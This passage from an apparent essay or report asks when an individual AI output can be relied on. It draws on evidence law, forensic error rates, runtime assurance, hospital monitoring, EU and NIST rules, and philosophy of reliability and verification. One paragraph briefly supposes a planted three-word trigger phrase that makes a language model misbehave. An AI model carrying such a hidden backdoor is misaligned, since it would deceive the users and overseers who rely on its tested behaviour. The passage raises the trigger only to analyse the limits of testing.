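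A judge can admit an expert's opinion without thinking it correct. Two experts who reach opposite conclusions by accepted methods may both testify, and the jury chooses between them. An expert may also explain general principles without applying them to the case. A statistician could tell the jury how often such classifiers are wrong and offer no opinion about the woman, but the jurors would have to decide for themselves how that error rate applies to her.

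### Valid in principle and valid as applied

In 2016 PCAST, President Obama's council of science advisers, gave scientific definitions of both parts of this legal test. It was considering forensic methods that compare samples, such as fingerprints or hair, to decide whether they come from the same source.

*Foundational validity* means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. If the method depends on human judgement, the studies must have many examiners decide many cases with known answers, much like running a model on a test set. PCAST insisted that experience, professional consensus and certification are no substitute for measured error rates.

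*Validity as applied* concerns the use of the method in practice. Tests must have shown that the examiner can apply it reliably, and other scientists must be able to check from the procedures, results and laboratory notes whether the examiner did so in this case. The examiner must also report the method's error rates, show that the samples in the earlier studies are relevant to the case, and claim no more than those studies support.

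In DNA analysis, the chance that two people share the same full profile is tiny, but the chance that a laboratory mixes up or contaminates a sample is much higher. An expert who quotes only the first number makes a match seem more certain than it is.

Forensic examiners often overstated their evidence. In 2002, the FBI re-examined its microscopic hair comparisons using DNA tests and found that 11 per cent of the samples its scientists had matched came from different people. Initial results from a later review showed that examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95 per cent of the cases where prosecutors used hair testimony against a defendant at trial.

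Even an accurate error rate can be misread if the number of people compared is ignored. If a method wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 50 comparisons, and investigators compare a crime-scene print with those of 1,000 people, one of whom left it, they can expect about 20 false matches as well as the true one. Each match has only about a 1 in 21 chance of being right.

PCAST offered scientific advice and left admissibility to judges, but its report influenced the law. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, a participant in the rule-making recalls that the report convinced them that forensic testimony needed better safeguards. The rule used to require that the expert "has reliably applied" the method, but its current wording applies to the opinion itself. An expert who ran the classifier correctly but told the jury that a score of 90 per cent proves disease would have trouble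 meeting the current wording.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by having a non-expert report a machine's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

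The federal committee on evidence rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the rule would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert, if the same statement from a witness would count as expert testimony. The rule would have exempted the output of simple instruments such as thermometers.

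Many people who commented thought "machine-generated" too broad. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It keeps the four requirements and adds these provisions:

- The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof.
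- That party must give the other side reasonable notice.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But an expert may overcome this by describing the training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. A low average error rate can therefore make up for a missing explanation under the draft, provided the validation cases resemble the one in court.

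Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, doubts that the rule against hearsay would help. That rule exists because the other side cannot cross-examine a person who is not in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system even in court. Bellin disagrees and proposes hearsay law as the solution.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before seeking any further comment on the revised draft. When they met in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already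 put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

Commenters disagree about how much the delay matters. Some told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

### Can a probability alone justify a verdict?

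Suppose only ten of a thousand spectators at a rodeo paid, and the organiser sues a man who was there for not paying. The judge admits the statistic as reliable, and the court knows nothing else about the man. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, but most lawyers think the organiser should lose. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this kind of puzzle famous in 1977.

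The argument for holding the man liable uses the same reasoning as the cost-based threshold. If the organiser sued all thousand spectators, a court would make ten mistakes by finding them all liable and 990 by dismissing every claim. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has also argued that all evidence depends on generalisations, even eyewitness testimony, which we trust because people in the witness's position are usually right.

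Opponents reply that the eyewitness's evidence is connected to what this man did. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the connection should be causal, as when the witness reports seeing him climb the fence because he climbed it. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would look much the same. The three also gave a practical reason to care about sensitivity, since buying a ticket would not protect a spectator if courts held people liable on attendance figures alone.

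Martin Smith distinguishes the two cases by whether an error would need explaining. If the eyewitness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but no explanation is needed if the man turns out to be one of the ten who paid, since we already knew that ten people had.

DNA evidence is a problem for all these accounts. Courts have convicted people mainly on a match found by searching a database, and the strength of such a match depends on how rare the profile is. Defenders of these accounts can reply that the match is causally connected to whoever left the sample. But the same could be true of many statistics if we knew more about how they arose, so the two kinds of evidence are hard to distinguish.

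A classifier's score may or may not be sensitive to whether a patient is ill. The model that gives every patient 30 per cent is like the attendance figures, because the woman would get the same score whether she was ill or not. The hospital's ordinary classifier does respond to her scan and blood results, but if she takes the drug that distorts those results, her high score is much less sensitive to the disease. Calibration does not distinguish these cases. Discrimination among patients like her, meaning how well the scores separate those who are ill from those who are not, is closer to what Enoch and his colleagues require.

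Courts' reluctance to rely on statistics alone should not carry over unchanged to medicine, because a doctor who ignores a good probability may leave a sick patient untreated, whereas a court that dismisses a claim leaves the defendant alone. The objection is stronger when an organisation uses an output against someone, for instance to accuse them of fraud.

### How engineers limit the damage

Safety engineers begin by writing down the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For automated vehicles, they call these conditions the operational design domain. It might be mapped city streets in daylight and dry weather, at less than 50 kilometres an hour. A test result then supports using the system only inside this domain, so a car that encounters fog has to slow down, stop or hand over control.

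Safety engineers also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim rests on narrower ones, each of which needs evidence. For the classifier, the main claim might be that doctors at this hospital can safely use it to decide on treatment. A narrower claim would be that a high score is right often enough in every group of patients. To support that claim, the engineers would have to list the medicines that affect blood results, and they might find the problem with the drug before it affected a patient.

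Safety cases can also give false comfort, because their writers usually want the system approved. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

Runtime assurance protects against errors that all this work has missed. Engineers pair a learned controller, which may perform very well but which nobody can fully verify, with a backup simple enough to verify. The system then checks every command:

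1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the command went ahead.
3. If it could, the system carries out the command.
4. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second. The distance it needs to stop is

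20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The learned controller may hold its speed at 80 metres from the obstacle, but the backup must start braking before the gap falls to 50 metres. This protects the passengers even if the learned controller would have kept going.

Runtime assurance checks whether a particular command may go ahead, which is very close to judging admissibility. It doesn't need a probability that the command is right, because it allows any command that leaves the system able to reach a safe state. This only works if such a state exists. A car can usually stop, but a hospital has no equivalent for a patient who may be seriously ill. The monitor also needs to detect obstacles, and in many cars it relies on a learned model to do so.

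### What engineers still cannot do

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that combining learned components with physical systems requires a new engineering discipline, and names ten research gaps.

Two of these concern data. Engineers need tools for specifying and collecting the data a safe component requires, and public benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A third is the lack of learning methods that keep risk low when the mix of scenarios changes. Suppose a car causes 1 unit of harm per thousand trips in clear weather and 10 in fog. If 5 per cent of trips are foggy, the average is 1.45 units, which would meet a limit of 2. If fog rises to 30 per cent of trips, the same car averages 3.7 units and exceeds the limit, so the first figure alone would not show whether the car is safe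 enough in foggier conditions.

The next two gaps are practical ways to stop models learning non-causal patterns, or at least to detect when they have, and less laborious methods for explaining predictions. Another two concern uncertainty. Most calibration methods were designed for a single label or number, but a self-driving car predicts the paths of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian around it. Researchers lack general methods for representing uncertainty about such predictions and for calibrating it.

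The last three gaps are about testing. Researchers run the leading verification methods on small image collections, with models far simpler than the vision models in cars. Those methods also mostly check small changes to an image, which do not represent a change in the weather. The National Academies therefore want new approaches to verification as well as faster versions of the old ones. They call for ways to test whole systems in use, on which they found very little work, and for measures tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios. They add that meaningful safety measures for a model are almost impossible to develop if the model cannot detect when it has left its operating domain.

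### What hospitals should see before and after they start

In medicine, a model needs external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from places or periods that its developers did not use. The tumour detectors in WILDS did much worse at a new hospital, so a hospital should not rely on the developer's own test set. Patients, equipment and treatments also change, so a model that did well before deployment still needs monitoring afterwards.

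In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) turns these ideas into a "minimum evidence package" based on three promises. The developer supplies evidence for each promise, and the hospital's governance body and clinical safety officer verify it.

| Promise | Evidence | If results get materially worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Overall performance and calibration | Recalibrate or retrain, find the cause, possibly suspend |
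| Scope and equity | The same measures for each relevant group | Recalibrate, exclude groups from the stated use, possibly suspend |
| Shift and uncertainty | Quality of the probabilities, and how uncertain the model is or how often it abstains | Retrain and verify again, possibly suspend |

Staff repeat the checks every year, and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. Kelly means a professional agreement, not a legally binding contract. The agreement's main advantage over a plain list of measures is that it names who must act when a measure gets worse.

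Kelly's triggers are less convincing. Kelly acknowledges that many of these measures have no accepted threshold, and suggests treating a statistically significant rise in calibration error as a breach. Small hospitals would often miss such a rise. Suppose a model gives 20 patients a year a 90 per cent chance of having a disease. On a conventional 5 per cent test, the hospital could call a fall in the disease rate significant only if 15 or fewer of them were ill. If the true rate had dropped to 80 per cent, that would happen in only about 37 per cent of years. Because the test compares a model with its own starting point, a poorly calibrated model also passes as long as it gets no worse. For models that predict outcomes, as in the radiotherapy example, successful treatment can itself make the calibration worse.

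The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses some device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Kelly notes that using the device on a new population outside the plan may require a new application.

### What the EU requires, and what NIST recommends

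Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. Three of the Act's articles affect when someone may rely on an output.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against adversarial examples. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and Article 15 does not mention calibration.

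Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. The Act's clearest condition on the use of a single output applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

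After a decision based on certain high-risk systems, Article 86 lets anyone significantly affected demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person refused a loan because of a credit score could use this right. The woman at the hospital probably could not, because Article 86 covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, and diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products.

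The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so it appears to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

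In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary, like the EU's 2019 guidelines. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It includes robustness under "valid and reliable" and does not list calibration separately. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but advises stopping development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable.

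| Institution or procedure | Method, system or single output? | Who decides? | What happens after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court, Rule 702 | The method and its application in one case | The judge; a jury may then weigh the evidence | The jury does not hear the testimony |
| US court, draft Rule 707 (not in force) | The AI system and its output in one case | The judge | The judge excludes the output |
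| Forensic science, PCAST's criteria | The method and the examiner's use of it | Scientists advise, judges decide | The claim is scientifically invalid, but a judge may still admit it |
| Safety case | The system in a stated domain | The regulator or an independent assessor | The system stays out of service or gets a narrower domain |
| Runtime assurance | A single command | An automatic monitor, within limits set by engineers | The backup takes over |
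| Hospital, Kelly's evidence package | The system, overall and by group | The governance body and clinical safety officer | They require corrections or suspend the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The system | The provider first, then the authorities | Authorities can order corrections or withdrawal, or impose fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design and, in use, a single output | The person overseeing the system | That person can disregard or reverse the output |
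| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A single decision, after the event | The organisation that made it must explain it | The person can complain to the authorities, but the article does not reverse the decision |
| NIST framework | The system | The organisation using the framework | NIST advises stopping if the risk is unacceptable, but cannot enforce this |

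## Should the field aim to certify individual outputs?

People have to act on single outputs, so the field could try to certify each one as fit for use. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether it should. Some think a good record is all a user needs, while others want users to be able to inspect the reasons for an output. Others want computers to check each output against an exact specification. Still others would leave the decision to hospitals, courts and regulators, and have the field supply them with evidence. Checking individual outputs works where someone can specify what a correct output is and a computer can test for it. That is rarely possible for a diagnosis, which strengthens the case for leaving the decision to institutions.

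### Is a good record enough?

In 2024 the philosophers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argued that users need AI systems to be reliable and to report how reliable they are, but do not need them to deserve moral trust. On their account, trusting someone morally means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. People rely on this kind of trust when they have no record of past performance to judge by. For example, someone who lets an untrained partner cut their hair has no past haircuts to judge by, but can expect the partner to be careful. A classifier that developers have tested on labelled cases does have a record, so its users can judge it by that instead of relying on moral trust.

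Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores allegations of child mistreatment out of 20. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the long term. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory, and otherwise staff decide whether to investigate. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. Staff would still need to know whether that person's scores were accurate, and good character is little evidence of accuracy. Dorsch and Deroy would prefer the tool to report how reliable each score is and which facts would have changed it.

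This is persuasive about how little a moral machine would add. But Dorsch and Deroy use "reliability score" for two different things. One is the F1 score, which they describe as a model's confidence in a prediction. It actually combines precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of real positives that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

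If the classifier at the invented hospital has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, its F1 score is 0.72. That score is the same for every patient, so it can't help the doctor tell patients apart. Dorsch and Deroy also recommend probabilities that vary from case to case, which could help. Their argument then depends on how accurate those probabilities are for each patient, and a calibrated probability can still be far too high for someone who takes the drug that distorts blood results.

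A reply in the same journal that year agreed that users should make full use of reliability scores, but argued that some gaps would remain. The training data may be old or unrepresentative, and someone has to choose which scores to report. These gaps are larger for general-purpose language models, which people use for tasks that nobody has tested and that may have no agreed right answer. A benchmark result is a poor guide to how well a model will draft a letter to a bereaved family. Dorsch and Deroy think using AI in novel situations without the required training is a bad idea, but according to the reply, people will do it anyway, partly because the stakes are often unclear when a model has so many uses.

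The reply concludes, modestly, that morally trustworthy machines could help to fill these gaps, if anyone could build them. But good intentions would not make a model accurate at a task it had never done. The reply also suggests relying on engineers, regulators and the legal system to choose suitable scores, which seems more practical.

Experiments also cast doubt on whether communicating reliability is enough. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. The combination often outperformed people alone, but on average it did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not reliably change this.

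### From a reliable process to a justified belief

The philosophical basis for relying on a good record is process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but on their view scientists are justified in believing its results if the simulation is trustworthy most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to algorithms in general, including learned models.

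Computational reliabilists look at more than test accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence: how well the system works technically, how soundly it puts medical or scientific concepts into practice, and whether outsiders can scrutinise and correct it. They also treat the doctor and the classifier as one process, so a patient may accept their joint diagnosis if the two, following a fixed procedure, are reliable at such diagnoses. Reliability gives people reasons to treat outputs as "admissible inputs to action", which is very close to the admissibility the doctor needs. But further information can override these reasons, and Ferrario and colleagues say that their claims about reliability apply to the process, not to any single use of it.

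One difficulty is deciding which cases to count. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that an AI system can be reliable over the inputs it typically meets but unreliable over all possible ones, and argues for restricting the range. The range also matters for other software. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software included parts that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4. On the new rocket's first flight, in 1996, a value for horizontal velocity was too large for the 16 bits the software allowed for it, and the rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. The software's good record came from flights with lower horizontal velocities. A doctor who asks whether the classifier's record covers this patient faces the reference class problem again.

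Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, objected that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. He imagined a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally labels one a hippopotamus. That mistake makes us doubt that Roger knows what a cube is.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that one terrible error need not make an algorithm unreliable, because it may be a chance fault. Durán suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, and some of the evidence for the algorithm's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one of his examples, the NarxCare software wrongly flagged a woman as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, a possibility its assessors had not considered.

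This reply is less useful for learned classifiers. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, notes that once any random settings are fixed, a model generally gives the same output for the same input. A classifier that misreads a scan will therefore misread it again, so almost all its errors count as systematic. On Durán's account, the hospital should then find out what its evidence missed, but it often learns that something is missing only after the classifier gets a patient wrong.

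Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, use Humphreys's argument to deny that error rates alone can settle how far a belief is justified. In their example, an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements says that a patient can have chemotherapy. An AI system that is right in 990 of 1,000 says that she can't. If the two make their errors independently, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are

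(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 5.2

or a probability of about 84 per cent. A reliabilist therefore has a good reason to believe the AI, although with less confidence than its record of 99 per cent suggests.

Suppose the AI had chosen from hundreds of diagnoses and picked one that no doctor would have considered. The strangeness of the answer would be evidence that this was one of the AI's rare mistakes, and the error rate doesn't reflect that evidence. A reliabilist can accept this and combine the error rate with everything else known about the case, but would then no longer be relying on the AI's record alone.

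### Must anyone be able to see the reasons?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. A separate explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

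Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate. She reports that a few simple rules, applied to records with meaningful entries such as age and number of previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. COMPAS draws on more than a hundred facts about a person, so a typing error could affect someone's parole without anyone noticing.

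Seeing the reasons for the score could help the doctor in a way that no average can. If the classifier showed that the woman's high score came mainly from her blood results, the doctor might ask about her medicines and discover the drug, even if the hospital had never recorded it for any patient.

Shakhovska and colleagues also want to certify a model's reasons, because their separation theorem shows that two models can match on all test results and still work differently. They propose a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions in which

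coverage ≥ 1 − α and explanation fidelity ≥ 1 − β

Here coverage has its meaning from conformal prediction, and fidelity measures how closely the model's use of its inputs matches a reference pattern. The system should abstain outside the envelope. In one test, abstaining when a monitor detected conditions outside the envelope cut the error rate by 28 per cent. However, the envelope covers conditions such as data drift and scarcity, and a patient inside it can still receive a wrong diagnosis, so it does not certify individual outputs either.

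Shen argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen defines trusting a model as expecting it to meet a stated contract, such as an error rate below 5 per cent for the patients of a particular hospital. Anyone who can run the model at will can test it against such a contract without looking inside. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. For a complicated system, looking inside is also not enough. Programmers who have read their code still test it, and Shen repeats Donald Knuth's warning that a program he had proved correct but never tried might contain bugs.

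The claim that testing is sufficient follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, but it doesn't account for how long testing can take. Suppose someone has planted a three-word phrase that makes a language model misbehave. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data needed and help when nobody can state the contract precisely.

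Shen's argument is compatible with the separation theorem because Shen's tester can try any input, not just the original test data. Neither result shows that a hospital with a limited budget would find the fault.

Contracts like the one for the hospital's patients are also about performance across many cases. A hospital can measure the model's error rate for women over seventy by testing it on enough of them with known diagnoses, but that won't reveal whether a particular woman's blood results are misleading. Shen's argument is therefore stronger against requiring interpretability before approving a system than against giving the doctor an explanation for one patient. That explanation still has to be faithful to the model, and people who read models' explanations tend to become overconfident in the models' answers.

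### Checking outputs one by one

For some outputs, a check can guarantee that a particular answer is correct, even if the program that produced it has a poor record and gives no explanation. If a program factors 8,633 as 89 times 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, however often the program is wrong about other numbers. Mathematicians use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, in the same way.

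Other checks are weaker. Software that passes a hundred tests may fail on the next input. If another language model does the checking, users need to know its error rate, so they are again relying on a record of past performance.

Every check also needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. Even with a formal proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. A hospital's computer can check that a new appointment does not clash with an old one, but it cannot check a diagnosis like this, because its correctness depends on what is happening in the woman's body. The hospital needs the slower test to find that out.

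In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending formal checks to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

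Supporters of certification argue that testing cannot rule out rare failures, and that for a system capable of causing a catastrophe a single failure may be too many. They want the kind of quantitative guarantee that engineers give for other dangerous machines. People could read and argue about the specification that a system must meet, which they cannot do with the workings of a large neural network.

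Suppose an AI system controls a drip, and the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood must not exceed 5 milligrams per litre. The world model assumes that the patient's body clears the drug from between 4 and 8 litres of blood per hour. If the drip runs at a constant rate and the patient starts with none of the drug, the concentration rises towards

drip rate / clearance

If a patient clears the drug at 4 litres per hour, a drip of 20 milligrams per hour can never raise its concentration above 20/4, or 5 milligrams per litre. The verifier can prove this before the drip starts, so the hospital has a certificate for one action on one patient. But if the patient's kidneys are failing and she clears only 2 litres per hour, the concentration will approach 10 milligrams per litre. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a clearance rate that is wrong for her.

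Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that people still have to establish whether the symbols match reality. In his view, scientists are far from having precise enough models of things as complicated as the human body, or the data about its current state that such models would need.

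The specification can also be hard to write. "No more than 5 milligrams per litre" is easy to state precisely, but "does not harm the patient" is much harder, and fair treatment of families accused of neglect is harder still. Shen notes that researchers have defined fairness in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other. Shen still wants developers to keep trying to state such goals in computable terms, because trust in a system means little until someone says what it is supposed to do.

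Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a specification meant to rule out errors like Roger's. It would require a model's answer to every input to fall within a set distance of the truth, with distance based on human judgements of similarity. They object that no finite set of tests could show that a model meets this requirement. Enforcing it might also mean rejecting the most accurate models in favour of ones whose mistakes merely look more familiar.

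Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer some of these doubts by making the world model more cautious. If it allows for a clearance as low as 2 litres per hour, the highest safe drip rate falls from 20 to 10 milligrams per hour. That protects patients with failing kidneys, but it also limits everyone else to the lower rate. The hospital could instead measure each patient's kidney function and refuse to start the drip if the result is outside the assumed range, much as safety engineers restrict a car to certain roads and weather. This seems workable for a drip, where a few measurements cover most of what matters, but nobody has a comparable list for child welfare.

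### Leaving the decision to institutions

Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject "trustworthy AI" as a goal for the technology itself. On one philosophical account, to trust someone is to assume they have some goodwill. On another, trust is mutual, because people who are trusted become more willing to trust in return. Current AI systems are capable of neither goodwill nor trust. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's theory does apply to objects. He argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think this attitude would be dangerous for anyone who deploys or regulates AI.

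They do think most people could reasonably take this attitude to the institutions that manage AI, if those institutions work well. They criticise the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines for treating trust in a technology and trust in the social system around it as the same thing, which they find nearly as doubtful as assuming that trusting a prison system is the same as trusting a prisoner.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to that expert group, dismissed "trustworthy AI" in 2019 as a marketing story. One worry is that the label leads people to trust a product more than they should. A hospital that buys a "trustworthy" classifier may think it can rely on the result for each patient, when the tests established only how well the classifier performs on average. Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose that scientists and policymakers write "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" where the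 two would mean the same.

Misplaced reliance can kill people. Shen mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed. But that crash is not evidence about the label "trustworthy". A defender of the guidelines could say that the word is only a heading for a list of concrete requirements, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves find many of the guidelines' practical recommendations valuable. Changing the word would do little good if hospitals still misread averages.

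If machines cannot be trusted in this sense, people with the proper authority have to decide whether an output is admissible, and the field can provide evidence for their decision. Schmidt and Blatt point out that most advanced computational systems are too complex for anyone to reasonably check every logical step. A doctor cannot check the training data, the scanner and the calibration herself, so she depends on others to have checked them. Defenders of computational reliabilism also accept that a reliable result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

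In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen argues that opaque models do not fit the usual account of trust among scientists, in which researchers rely on work they cannot check because some other responsible expert can answer for it. If a model whose workings nobody fully knows does part of the work, there may be no such expert. This is a problem for institutions such as hospitals, where a committee might approve a classifier that neither its members nor anyone they could ask understands.

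The committee has a good argument for approving the classifier on the strength of trials and monitoring, since doctors prescribe drugs whose workings are poorly understood on the same basis. But trials and monitoring again provide only averages, so somebody still has to judge whether this woman is an exception. That person needs time, information about her and the power to ignore the score. If the hospital provides none of these, the doctor will take the blame for mistakes without having the means to prevent them.

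### Where the positions part

The disagreement is partly about whether individual probabilities exist. If the woman had a true probability of disease, developers could try to estimate it and certify how close they had come. If Dawid is right that there is no such number, they can certify only that a well-tested method gives 90 per cent on the basis of certain facts. Someone then has to judge whether those facts are enough, which is easier if they can see which ones the model used. Formal checks avoid the question when correctness does not depend on a probability, as when checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633.

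Tests, like proofs, need a specification. The labels in a test set are a specification by example, since they record the right output for each case. Where nobody can say what would count as a right answer, there is nothing to prove and no error rate to measure. Nobody can specify a right answer for the letter to the bereaved family, so a person has to read it before the hospital sends it.

The positions also differ in what they imply about blame and compensation when an error causes harm. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if the result is wildly wrong and people would not notice the cause or would think the cause irrelevant. Since nobody can yet predict these errors, they conclude that nobody will be to blame for some of the harm, and that victims should be able to get compensation without identifying who was at fault. Developers would still be to blame for errors that proper testing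 would have found, and for concealing the risk of strange ones.

Average rates of harm are well suited to budgeting for a scheme that compensates harmed patients, even though a doctor cannot use them to decide what to do about one patient. If the classifier seriously harms 20 of every 10,000 patients and each of those 20 receives £50,000, the total is £1 million, or £100 for every patient classified. The hospital can set this money aside without knowing who the 20 will be. Guaranteed payments could make developers less careful, but a fund could charge more for classifiers that cause more harm.

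Compensation cannot undo an unnecessary operation, so it does not replace a judgement about the woman's own case. But a hospital that has to pay for its mistakes has a financial reason to make that judgement carefully and to find out which medicines distort its blood tests. If no one compensates the patient, she has a stronger claim to see the reasons for her diagnosis and to wait for the slower test.
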